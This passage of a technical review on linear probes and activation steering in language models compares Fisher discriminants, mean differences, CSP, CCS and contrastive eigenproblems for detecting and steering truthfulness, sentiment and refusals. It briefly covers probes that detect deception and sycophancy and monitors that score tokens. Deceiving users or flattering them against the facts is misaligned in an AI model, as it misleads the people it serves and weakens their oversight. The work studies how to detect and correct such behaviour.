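|---|---|---|
| Computer science, Shakespeare | 1.238 (p < 0.001) | 1.267 (p < 0.001) |
| Information security, theory of computation | 1.268 (p < 0.001) | 1.195 (p < 0.001) |
| Hateful, non-hateful tweets | 0.416 (p = 0.025) | 0.492 (p = 0.130) |

The means of the academic pairs also differed clearly, which is a problem for this test unless the researchers subtracted each class's own mean before shuffling. The paper doesn't describe this step. Suppose two classes both have the identity matrix in 50 dimensions as their covariance, and their means are 10 standard deviations apart. With 100 sentences per class, noise gives an F of about 0.82. Shuffling mixes the two classes in each group, which adds the same large term along the mean difference to both covariance matrices. This term raises the denominator of F much more than the numerator, so the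 shuffled values fall to about 0.36. The difference in covariance would then appear highly significant even though the true covariances are identical.

The academic pairs probably differ in covariance, since their F values are about three times those of the tweets for the same number of sentences and dimensions. But the p-values overstate the evidence.

For the tweets, the means nearly coincided, so the shuffling was fair. The result was significant in one model (p = 0.025) but not in the other. When the researchers put a classification instruction before every tweet, the p-values rose to 0.058 and 0.165. With four tests on the same tweets, one p-value of 0.025 is weak evidence of a difference. Ponde and colleagues also split a Gaussian measure of the distance between the classes into a mean part and a covariance part, and the covariance part made up 93–94% of the total for the tweets. But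 computing this part requires inverting a 50-dimensional matrix estimated from 100 sentences, so it would be large even if the true covariances were equal.

Ponde and colleagues' test is too weak to support their conclusion that neither the location nor the shape of the activations carries a reliable signal of hate speech. The largest variances dominate F, so it could miss a large ratio between the classes' variances along a direction where the activations vary little. Averaging over tokens also cancels any signal that changes sign within a sentence. With 100 sentences in 50 dimensions, or two samples per dimension, even CSP's largest eigenvalue would stand out from noise only if one class had about 3.7 times the variance of the other along some direction.

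## Truthfulness and sentiment along a path from Fisher discriminant to mean difference

In the hallucination experiments, correcting the mean difference for within-class covariance improved detection. The same correction usually makes a direction worse for steering.

The first evidence of this came from research on truthfulness. Bajwa and Poesio trace it to Li and colleagues, who in 2023 trained a logistic probe on each attention head of a language model and picked the heads whose probes were most accurate. They then tried to make the model more truthful by adding a direction to those heads' outputs. Adding the mean difference worked much better than adding the probes' own directions or a direction found without labels. Marks and Tegmark later found that the mean difference also had the largest effect on a model's judgement of whether a statement was true, even on statements unlike the training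 data. In their 7-billion-parameter model, however, it classified statements less accurately than the logistic probe.

Those studies compared a few fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a path of directions between the Fisher discriminant and the mean difference to find where along it detection and steering each work best.

### The path and its units

The path consists of the unit vectors

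w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. When λ is very large, λI swamps Σ_W, the inverse is close to I/λ, and w_λ becomes the mean difference. As λ approaches zero, w_λ becomes the Fisher discriminant, provided Σ_W has an inverse.

These experiments have fewer examples than dimensions, so the within-class covariance matrix has no inverse. The limit at the Fisher end of the path is then the part of Δμ that is orthogonal to every training example's deviation from its class mean. Along this direction, all training examples of a class get exactly the same score, so the training data look perfectly separated even if the direction separates new data poorly.

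The useful range of λ depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker therefore express it in units of

τ = tr(Σ_W)/d,

the average within-class variance per dimension, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and d the number of dimensions. At the layers they used, τ was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Setting λ = 1 would give almost the mean difference in Llama and hardly any regularization in Gemma.

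Adding λI to the estimated covariance matrix Σ_W is equivalent to shrinkage, because Σ_W + λI equals (1 − γ)Σ_W + γτI up to a scale factor, with γ = λ/(λ + τ). Here τI is the spherical covariance matrix with the same total variance as Σ_W. The two matrices get equal weight when λ = τ.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows what happens between the two ends of the path. In that example, truth moves an activation along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature moves it along (1, 1). Suppose truth shifts the activation by 2, and the within-class variance is 51 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), so τ = 26.

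| λ | Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (0.72, −0.69) | 0.84 |
| τ | (0.90, −0.43) | 0.69 |
| 10τ | (1.00, −0.09) | 0.62 |
| ∞ (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0.61 |

Detection gets worse down the table, but steering may get better. A push of length 1 along the Fisher discriminant moves the activation only 0.72 in the direction of truth. The push also moves the activation by 0.69 along the second coordinate, which the discriminant uses only to cancel the unrelated feature.

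Detection is best at λ = 0 here only because the example assumes the covariance matrix is known exactly. With an estimated matrix, some regularization helps, as it did for CSP.

### Comparing directions at an equal side effect

A direction can appear to steer well simply because it disturbs the model more, so Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions with their side effects on unrelated text held equal.

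Their intervention replaces an activation h with h + a‖h‖w, where a is the strength of the push. It starts at the last token of the prompt and continues through any answer tokens. To measure the side effect, they applied the same push to 200 sentences from Wikipedia and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without it:

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p_T),

where p₀ is the original distribution, p_T is the distribution after the push, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. They took the value of K that the mean difference produced at a fixed strength, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats depending on the model and concept, and used it as the budget for every other direction.

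They tried each direction at six strengths and estimated its effect at the budget by interpolation. For small pushes, K grows with the square of the strength, so they interpolated along √K. The choice of budget didn't matter much, since the best steering direction was always at 3τ or beyond for budgets from a quarter of the original to four times the original.

The budget covers only the next token of neutral sentences, so two directions with the same K could still differ in how much they disrupt long answers or responses to prompts about the concept itself.

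### Where detection and steering peak

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer slightly before the middle. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from 2,944 true and false answers to half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested the directions on the other half. The steering effect was the change in the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them held out. The steering prompt was the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words.

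The last two columns of the table give the steering effect at λ = τ as a multiple of the mean difference's effect. The final column comes from a control experiment that used matching texts for detection and steering.

| | Best AUROC | Detection peaks at | Steering peaks at | Steering at λ = τ | With matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
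| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

Detection peaked near λ = τ in all six cases, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering always peaked closer to the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ.

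For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. No direction on the path clearly beat the mean difference. The largest gain was 9.6%, in Qwen, just short of the 10% that the researchers had required in advance. The absolute effects were modest. Steering with the mean difference raised the true answer's log-probability margin over the best false answer by 0.33 to 0.60, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 1.4 to 1.8.

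Sentiment looked like an exception. The best detector steered about as well as the mean difference (0.99 to 1.11 times its effect), and a direction between the two steered better than either. When the researchers chose that direction on one held-out set and tested it on another, its effect was 27% to 56% larger than that of the mean difference.

Much of this exception arose because the detector and steering used different texts. The detector had used the first 120 words of each review, while steering acted on a prompt containing only the first 24 words and the added phrase. When both used the shorter prompt in the control experiment, the advantage of the intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. At λ = τ, the steering effect fell to between 22% and 54% of the mean difference's effect.

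Those last figures make the conflict between the two tasks look larger than it is, because the best detector also moved. In Llama it was now at 32τ, so the direction that steered at 22% was no longer the best detector. In all six cases, detection still peaked closer to the Fisher end than steering did.

The matched texts also produced an odd result for truthfulness in Gemma, where the direction at λ = τ steered 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference. Removing an instruction from the prompt had cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19, while the effect at λ = τ had fallen by less. The ratio may therefore be high only because the mean difference's effect shrank.

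Sadeghi and Becker repeated the original experiment at ten depths in each model. Steering peaked closer to the mean difference than detection did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, although the two peaks overlapped in four of them. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction steered more strongly than the mean difference only at some layers. At layer 18 of Llama, for example, its effect was 57% stronger, but the mean difference had only about a third of its layer 14 effect there.

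The detection scores apply to the last token of a finished text. A monitor might instead score every token and raise an alarm on the highest score. Using the highest score with the same directions lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10 for truthfulness and by 0.04 to 0.08 for sentiment, probably because the directions were fitted only to last tokens.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had already explained why the direction that best detects a signal can differ from the direction of the signal itself. Brain-imaging researchers often trained a classifier on many measurement channels and assumed that its largest weights marked the brain regions involved. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) warns that a surgeon who relied on a map of these weights could cut in the wrong place.

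The weights form a filter, and what the surgeon needs is its pattern, the same distinction that EEG researchers make for CSP. In one of their examples, two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) and share the covariance matrix

Σ_W = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15].

The class means differ only in channel 1, but the Fisher discriminant is proportional to (1, 2), so it gives channel 2 twice as much weight. Like electrode 2 in the earlier example, channel 2 only helps to cancel noise.

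To see why multiplying a filter by a covariance matrix gives its pattern, subtract the overall mean from h and let s = wᵀh be the score. Then look for a vector a such that

h = as + r,

where the remainder r is uncorrelated with s. Multiplying both sides by s and averaging removes r and leaves Σ_h w = a·Var(s), where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of all the data. The pattern is therefore

a = Σ_h w / Var(s).

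Each entry is the average change in one coordinate when the score rises by 1.

Multiplying the Fisher discriminant by the within-class covariance gave Δμ, and the overall covariance gives the same direction. If a fraction π of the examples belong to one class, the overall covariance is the within-class covariance plus a term for the distance between the means:

Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ.

Multiplying this by w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ gives

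Σ_h w = Δμ + π(1 − π)Δμ(ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ) = [1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ]Δμ.

The term in square brackets is a scalar, so the pattern points along Δμ. In the two-channel example, the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly identifies channel 1.

When the mean difference Δμ is used as a filter, its pattern is Σ_hΔμ. In the example with the unrelated feature, Δμ = (2, 0), and with classes of equal size Σ_hΔμ = (54, 50). This is almost the direction (1, 1) of the unrelated feature, so a score along the mean difference mostly tracks that feature. Something similar seems to happen in Gemma, where the mean difference steered well but detected truthfulness with an AUROC of only 0.60.

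Sadeghi and Becker used this distinction to predict the steering results. If behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δμ, then

effect of w_λ / effect of Δμ ≈ (a_λ / a_Δμ)·cos(w_λ, Δμ),

where a_λ and a_Δμ are the strengths at which each direction uses up the side-effect budget. Near the Fisher end, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. That predicts an effect well below the mean difference's. The formula also shows how an intermediate direction can win. It may lose little of the cosine while disturbing neutral text less, which leaves room for a harder push.

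The correlations between the predicted and measured curves ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. For truthfulness at λ = τ, the formula predicted 0.38 in Llama and 0.33 in Qwen, while the measured values were 0.21 and 0.25. Its prediction for Gemma was too low, at 0.33 against a measured 0.64, because much of Gemma's mean difference neither detects nor steers the concept. Its predictions for sentiment in Llama and Qwen were also too low, so some movement orthogonal to the mean difference must have affected the output in those cases.

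### What this means for CSP directions

Haufe and colleagues compared filters with patterns for a relative of CSP. Like CSP, this method maximizes a ratio of two variances, in this case EEG power in the alpha band over power in a slightly wider band. For the five strongest directions, they tested how well a single source in the brain could explain each filter and each pattern. The correlations were 0.96 to 0.98 for the patterns and 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters. All the filters had their largest weights over the centre of the head, although three of the signals came from the visual cortex at the back.

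For CSP itself, either class's covariance matrix usually gives the pattern. But if class B's sample variance along w is exactly zero, as can happen with fewer samples than dimensions, then Σ_B w is also zero and only class A's matrix gives a pattern.

To learn what a CSP direction represents in a language model, a researcher might compare it with directions whose meaning is known, such as one for sentiment. The comparison should use the pattern rather than the filter, because the filter could be almost orthogonal to the sentiment direction even if it extracts sentiment, or could have a large component along that direction only to cancel sentiment from its output.

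The conversion doesn't correct a bad filter. An overfitted CSP direction also has a pattern, which may look plausible. Haufe and colleagues recommend checking how well the extracted signal predicts the classes on new data before interpreting its pattern. Penalties on the weights don't remove the need for the conversion. In Haufe and colleagues' simulations with 64 channels, the correlation between a logistic filter and the true pattern was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty that favours sparse weights, and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. After conversion, all three correlations were at least 0.96.

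### Moving directions between models

The distinction also determines how to transfer a direction from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker ran the same 12,800 neutral texts through two models, A and B, and fitted a linear map that predicts B's activations from A's:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b.

They fitted a second map N in the opposite direction, so that h_A ≈ N h_B + c. A steering direction is a displacement. If A's activation moves by δ, the predicted activation in B moves by Mδ, since b cancels. A probe is a rule for computing a score, and substituting the second map into it gives

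wᵀh_A ≈ wᵀ(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)ᵀh_B + constant.

So the probe in model B is Nᵀw, and the steering direction is Mδ. Probes transferred into Gemma as if they were displacements kept at most 17% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. With the correct rule, they kept 86% to 91%.

Across all twelve combinations of concept and ordered model pair, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the target's steering effect, and did worse than the probes in eleven of the twelve. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that the models are more alike in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be changed.

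The count overstates the evidence for that conclusion. AUROC changes little with d′ near its maximum, so a probe can lose a third of its d′ and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. The transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of their d′, and by that measure they beat steering in nine of the twelve combinations. Because the maps came from neutral text, they predicted activations less accurately on the truthfulness and sentiment texts, which may explain some of the loss in steering. The twelve combinations also come from only three models, so they are not independent.

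### Abstention, conflicting instructions and deception

The gap between detection and steering was smaller for another concept, whether a model can answer a question. Sadeghi and Becker asked each model 4,000 trivia questions, sampled several answers to each, and built directions from the difference between questions where no sampled answer was correct and questions where at least one was. Detection reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.95. On questions where the models' wrong answers had been inconsistent, steering with the mean difference raised the rate of "I don't know" responses by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering with the best detector raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points with the same level of side effects. Neither direction would be a reliable defence against confident mistakes. On questions where the models consistently repeated a wrong answer, the mean difference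 raised the rate by only 2 to 5 points.

The contrast is much sharper in *How Language Models Choose Sides* by Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026). They gave models system and user instructions that contradicted each other, such as replying in JSON and replying in plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only 10% of these conflicts. They then tried to predict which instruction it would follow from its activations just before it answered.

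The plain mean difference reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81, a logistic probe reached 0.92, and a direction described as a variant of the mean difference reached 0.97. This variant is Σ_W⁻¹Δμ with very light regularization, which makes it the Fisher discriminant. A classifier given only which instructions were in conflict and how they were phrased reached 0.80, so the plain mean difference added almost nothing to that information.

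The researchers tested steering on four of the conflicts, where Llama followed the system instruction 13.2% of the time, not counting garbled responses. The Fisher discriminant separated the two outcomes best on these conflicts, but steering with it raised compliance only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four logistic probes, each trained on one conflict, raised compliance to 53.0%. Averaging probably cancelled features specific to a single conflict, since each of the four directions alone was much less effective than their average at the same steering strength. Some of the successes may not be real, because the automatic check for present tense counted verbs in the past tense, so a response written in the future tense could pass.

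Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the plain mean difference, so their results don't show whether it would have worked better than the Fisher discriminant. The two directions had an average cosine of 0.022 across layers, compared with about 0.012 for random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions. Steering along the Fisher discriminant therefore hardly moves the activations along the mean difference, which fits the discriminant's weak effect.

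In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the older pattern held for deception and for recognizing high-stakes situations. Logistic probes detected both best on new kinds of data, and mean differences did most to change the model's judgement of whether a transcript showed the behaviour. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim. A mean difference taken at the last token detected sycophancy best, and a logistic probe with a learned weighting of the tokens steered best. The sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in their final word. The researchers steered with a mean difference averaged over the whole reply, which diluted the signal, and never with the last-token version.

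Sadeghi and Becker's way of equalizing the pushes may also have favoured the mean difference. They scaled each direction, a unit vector w, so that a coefficient of 1 would close the gap between the class averages along w, which is wᵀΔμ. If w has a cosine of 0.3 with the mean difference, the push is 0.3 times as long as Δμ, and its component along Δμ is only 0.09 times as long as Δμ. With side effects held equal, they could push harder along such directions than along the mean difference.

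Changing the model's judgement of a transcript did not reliably change what it wrote either. For deception and high-stakes situations on new data, a second language model graded the steered responses and found little change in behaviour, even where the first model's judgement had changed a lot.

A logistic probe's direction can be close to the mean difference. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared the two directions in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. For compassion, the cosine similarity between them, averaged across layers, was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest activations overlapped more. Herbster and colleagues suggest that the logistic probe diverges from the mean difference when the classes are harder to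 separate.

A linear probe trained by least squares with an L2 penalty on large weights also lies exactly on the path from Fisher discriminant to mean difference, and a stronger penalty moves it toward the mean difference. A logistic probe behaves similarly, because its first training step from zero weights is along Δμ and a strong penalty keeps it from going much further. The logistic direction that Herbster and colleagues use to restore honesty in Llama is very close to the mean difference, but in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' experiments on the smaller Llama, the average cosine between logistic and mean-difference directions was 0.07. The name of the training method is therefore a poor guide to how a direction will steer, but the direction's cosine with the mean difference is easy to compute.

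## Eigenvalue methods for truth contrasts and attention heads

The truthfulness and sentiment experiments all started from labelled examples, and each method produced a single direction. Two newer methods work with second moments, which are averages of products of activations. One finds candidate truth directions without labels, and the other finds the directions along which two tokens match inside an attention head. Both return a list of directions, with numbers that indicate how many matter.

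### Searching for truth without labels

Labels are hard to get when people don't know the right answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs only yes-or-no questions, not their answers. For each question, the researcher writes one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", one of which is true, and takes the activation at the last token of each.

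The two texts differ in their last word as well as in truth. To remove the effect of the word, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". Call the results h⁺ and h⁻. The probe is p(h) = σ(wᵀh + b), as in logistic regression, and training minimizes the average over pairs of

[p(h⁺) − (1 − p(h⁻))]² + min{p(h⁺), p(h⁻)}².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is small when at least one of them is near zero. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 for both gives 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used the more accurate labelling when scoring.

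Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with their answers rebalanced between the two options, gave 67.2%, and a logistic probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. A misleading prompt also affected CCS less. After a prefix of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

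A mean difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations would not have found the truth direction here. It mostly reflects the difference between the two words, and it is exactly zero once each group's mean is subtracted. Suppose truth adds u to an activation and falsehood subtracts u. Then h⁺ contains +u when the right answer is yes and −u when it is no. With equal numbers of each, these contributions cancel in the average but still add to the variance. With labels, the researcher could regroup the texts into true and false, and the ordinary mean difference would work.

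### Turning the loss into an eigenproblem

Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to prevent the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) found that the loss contributes to accuracy beyond preventing this. They trained probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, using five datasets where CCS scored 87–100%. With only the consistency loss, accuracy fell to 60–70%, and preventing the constant 0.5 answer in other ways, such as fixing the length of w, didn't restore it. With only the confidence loss, accuracy stayed at 81–100%.

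They explain that confident outputs require large projections, so the confidence loss pushes w toward directions in which the activations vary a lot. Along directions where activations barely vary, every projection is close to zero, so each pair trivially looks consistent. Consistency is meaningful only when the sum of the two projections is small relative to their individual sizes.

That idea leads to an eigenproblem. Put the h⁺ vectors in the rows of a matrix X₊ and the h⁻ vectors in the same order in X₋. Let C = X₊ + X₋, which keeps what the members of each pair share, and D = X₊ − X₋, which keeps what separates them. With S = X₊ᵀX₊ + X₋ᵀX₋ and M = X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊,

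CᵀC = S + M and DᵀD = S − M.

Schouten and Bloem's difference version compares D with the original activations:

(DᵀD − S)w = μw.

If aᵢ and bᵢ are the projections of the i-th pair onto a unit vector w, the eigenvalue is μ = −2Σaᵢbᵢ. It is large when the projections have opposite signs and are far from zero, so it reflects both consistency and confidence. Using C instead of D gives the same eigenvectors in reverse order, because only the sign of M changes. In the earlier notation, the method is contrastive PCA with r = 2. This value is natural because the difference of two independent quantities has twice the variance of either.

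Their ratio version solves DᵀDw = μSw, the same generalized eigenproblem as CSP, and its eigenvalue is

μ = Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²).

This is 2 if the members of every pair are exact opposites, 1 if they are uncorrelated and 0 if they are identical.

The table covers three independent directions. The members of each pair are at +2 and −2 along the first, depending on their truth. A topic affects both members equally along the second, and the members vary independently of each other along the third.

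| | Average a² | Average ab | Variance of a − b | Difference eigenvalue, per pair | Ratio eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4 | −4 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Shared topic | 25 | 25 | 0 | −50 | 0 |
| Independent variation | 9 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 1 |

Both eigenproblems pick the truth direction. A simpler method from Burns and colleagues takes the top principal component of the pair differences. It would pick the direction of independent variation instead, because the differences have a variance of 18 along that direction and 16 along the truth direction.

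The ratio version can overfit much as CSP does. With fewer activations than dimensions (fewer than about 2,000 pairs in Llama-2-7b), a researcher could label half the pairs "yes" at random and still usually find a direction that gives h⁺ a score of +1 and h⁻ a score of −1 in those pairs, and the reverse in the others. That direction has the maximum ratio of 2. The difference version overfits less easily because it also requires large projections.

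### How the eigenproblems compare with CCS

Schouten and Bloem ran CCS from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets and compared it with both eigenproblems, which need no starting point. The table gives accuracies in percent for some of the datasets. "Answer" means the activation at the word that distinguishes the pair, and "period" means the activation at the full stop after it.

| Dataset and token | CCS: lowest, median, highest | Top principal component | Difference version | Ratio version |
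|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities, answer | 99, 99, 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Film reviews (IMDb), answer | 86, 87, 88 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| Entailment (SNLI), answer | 49, 86, 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| Cause and effect (COPA), answer | 51, 55, 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| Locations of cities, period | 98, 98, 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews, period | 92, 93, 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |

The eigenproblems matched CCS where it was reliable and fell within its range of results where it depended on the starting point, so their advantage is stability more than accuracy. The tests compared them with CCS and the principal-component method but included no supervised probe. The results give no reason to think they would close the gap of about 12 points that Burns and colleagues found between CCS and logistic regression.

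The principal-component method failed on some period tokens for the reason shown in the example. For both city locations and Amazon reviews, the second component of the pair differences scored over 90%, so the differences contained the signal, but another source of variance was larger.

### Reading the list of eigenvalues

If the pairs differ consistently in only one respect, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Schouten and Bloem found this for Amazon reviews. For COPA, where the model has to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event, two eigenvalues stood out. The texts with the most extreme scores along the top eigenvector showed that it separates unpleasant outcomes from pleasant ones. For example, after "The host served dinner to his guests", the option "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. The second eigenvector predicted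 the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly above the best of the 30 CCS runs.

Any method that reports only its top direction would have missed this signal. But looking at the second direction explains the result, since the second principal component of the pair differences scored 71%. Choosing that direction requires labels or a close reading of examples.

Schouten and Bloem judge the gaps between eigenvalues by eye. A researcher could estimate the noise level with a shuffling test like the one for CSP, pairing each h⁺ with the h⁻ of a randomly chosen question and solving for the eigenvalues again.

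The method extends to several variables at once. For each city, Schouten and Bloem used four statements: one placing it in the correct country, one placing it in a wrong country, and the negations of both. They either summed the four activations to form C or stacked all six pairwise differences to form D. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether they named the correct country, regardless of negation, and the third separated negated statements from the rest.

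A mean difference between negated and affirmative statements would have recovered only the third of these directions, because each group is half true and half false. But three mean differences would have recovered nearly the same space as the eigenvectors. Each of the four kinds of statement is always true or always false, so these contrasts are differences between four averages, and four points span at most three dimensions. Sorting the statements also required knowing the correct country. Schouten and Bloem describe the three directions as orthogonal, but eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen to be orthogonal.

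They also hoped to get separate directions for classifying and steering, but report that their equations give the same direction for both. For the ratio version, the eigenvector w is the classifier, and the filter-to-pattern conversion from brain imaging gives Sw as the direction to add when steering. Suppose the members of every pair differ only by a multiple of some vector t. Then DᵀD is a multiple of ttᵀ, so DᵀDw points along t. The eigenproblem makes Sw proportional to DᵀDw, so Sw also points along t.

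### When truth is not the most prominent contrast

COPA's sentiment direction is one case of a general problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that CCS's loss cannot distinguish truth from other binary properties of the questions. For any such property g, with values 0 and 1, a probe that outputs g for the "Yes" text and 1 − g for the "No" text has zero consistency loss and zero confidence loss. The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can compute g from the activations, so they also ran experiments.

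One experiment added "Banana" to half of a set of film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half, then applied unsupervised methods to activations from the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Accuracy at predicting the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. The top principal component and many of the CCS runs predicted the added word instead. In another experiment, each prompt included an opinion of the review from a character named Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion.

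At first this is puzzling, because both members of a pair contain the same added word, which should cancel in the difference. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that models also represent combinations of features. Let t be +1 for the text that answers "positive" and −1 for the one that answers "negative". Let v be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let c be +1 if "positive" is the right answer and −1 if not. If the activation contains

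ct·u + vt·g,

where u and g are now vectors, the difference between the members of a pair is 2cu + 2vg. Both terms average to zero over the dataset, so the normalization in CCS removes neither. Both have opposite signs in the two texts. A second-moment method therefore has no reason to prefer truth, and will return whichever of u and g is longer.

Their remedy, cluster normalization, first averages the two activations in each pair, which cancels everything multiplied by t but keeps the direct effect of the added word. It then clusters the pairs by these averages, and centres and rescales the "positive" and "negative" activations separately within each cluster. In a cluster where every text contains "Banana", vt·g is constant for each answer, so subtracting each answer's mean removes it. The truth signal remains if the cluster includes both texts whose right answer is "positive" and texts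 whose right answer is "negative".

The table shows the accuracies for sentiment in Mistral-7B.

| | Random word added | Alice's opinion added |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalization | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Top principal component with cluster normalization | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The method could remove the truth information it is meant to preserve. A review's sentiment is the same in both members of its pair, so it may show up in the pair's average. If the algorithm clustered positive and negative reviews separately, c would be constant within each cluster, and the normalization would remove truth along with the distraction. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the averages carry no information about truth, and their results suggest that this assumption mostly held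 here.

Cluster normalization may not help with less artificial distractions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, with a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy, and cluster normalization did not appreciably improve either CCS or the principal-component method. One possible reason is that the professor names a different number each time, so the pairs don't form two neat clusters.

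In another of their tests, the prompt asked whether a politician's statement was factually correct. Nearly every method's output matched the statement's political leaning better than its factual correctness. Only combinations of many principal components did better, which is consistent with the COPA result, where truth was among the components but not the top one. Canavan and colleagues found that such combinations helped with only some of the distractions.

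Unbalanced data cause a different failure. If every claim in the training set is correct, c never changes, so the normalization should remove the truth signal. CCS and the principal-component method did perform much worse in that case. But they worked about as well as usual when every claim was incorrect, which the same argument doesn't explain.

### What makes a query match a key

The second method applies to attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies each token's activation by one matrix to get a query q, and by another to get a key k. In Llama 3.1-8B, q and k each have 128 entries. The dot product qᵀk, divided by √128, is the score for how strongly the query's token attends to the key's token. We can't tell from the score alone which shared feature made it high.

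Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, isolate one feature at a time by comparing keys that match the query on that feature with keys that don't. Suppose two independent features z₁ and z₂, each with mean zero, determine both vectors:

q = B₁z₁ + B₂z₂ and k = A₁z₁′ + A₂z₂′.

For each query, take a key k⁺ with z₁′ = z₁ and a key k⁻ with a different z₁′. Give both keys the same value of z₂′. Now average the products. The terms that mix z₁ with z₂ vanish because the features are independent, which leaves

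E[qk⁺ᵀ] = B₁E[z₁z₁ᵀ]A₁ᵀ + B₂E[z₂z₂′ᵀ]A₂ᵀ,

E[qk⁻ᵀ] = B₁E[z₁z₁′ᵀ]A₁ᵀ + B₂E[z₂z₂′ᵀ]A₂ᵀ.

The last term is the same in both lines, so subtracting removes z₂ completely:

ΔC = B₁(E[z₁z₁ᵀ] − E[z₁z₁′ᵀ])A₁ᵀ.

If z₁ consists of three independent signs, each +1 or −1, it has eight possible values. The seven values that differ from z₁ average to −z₁/7, so the bracket is 8/7 times the identity matrix and ΔC has rank 3, the number of signs.

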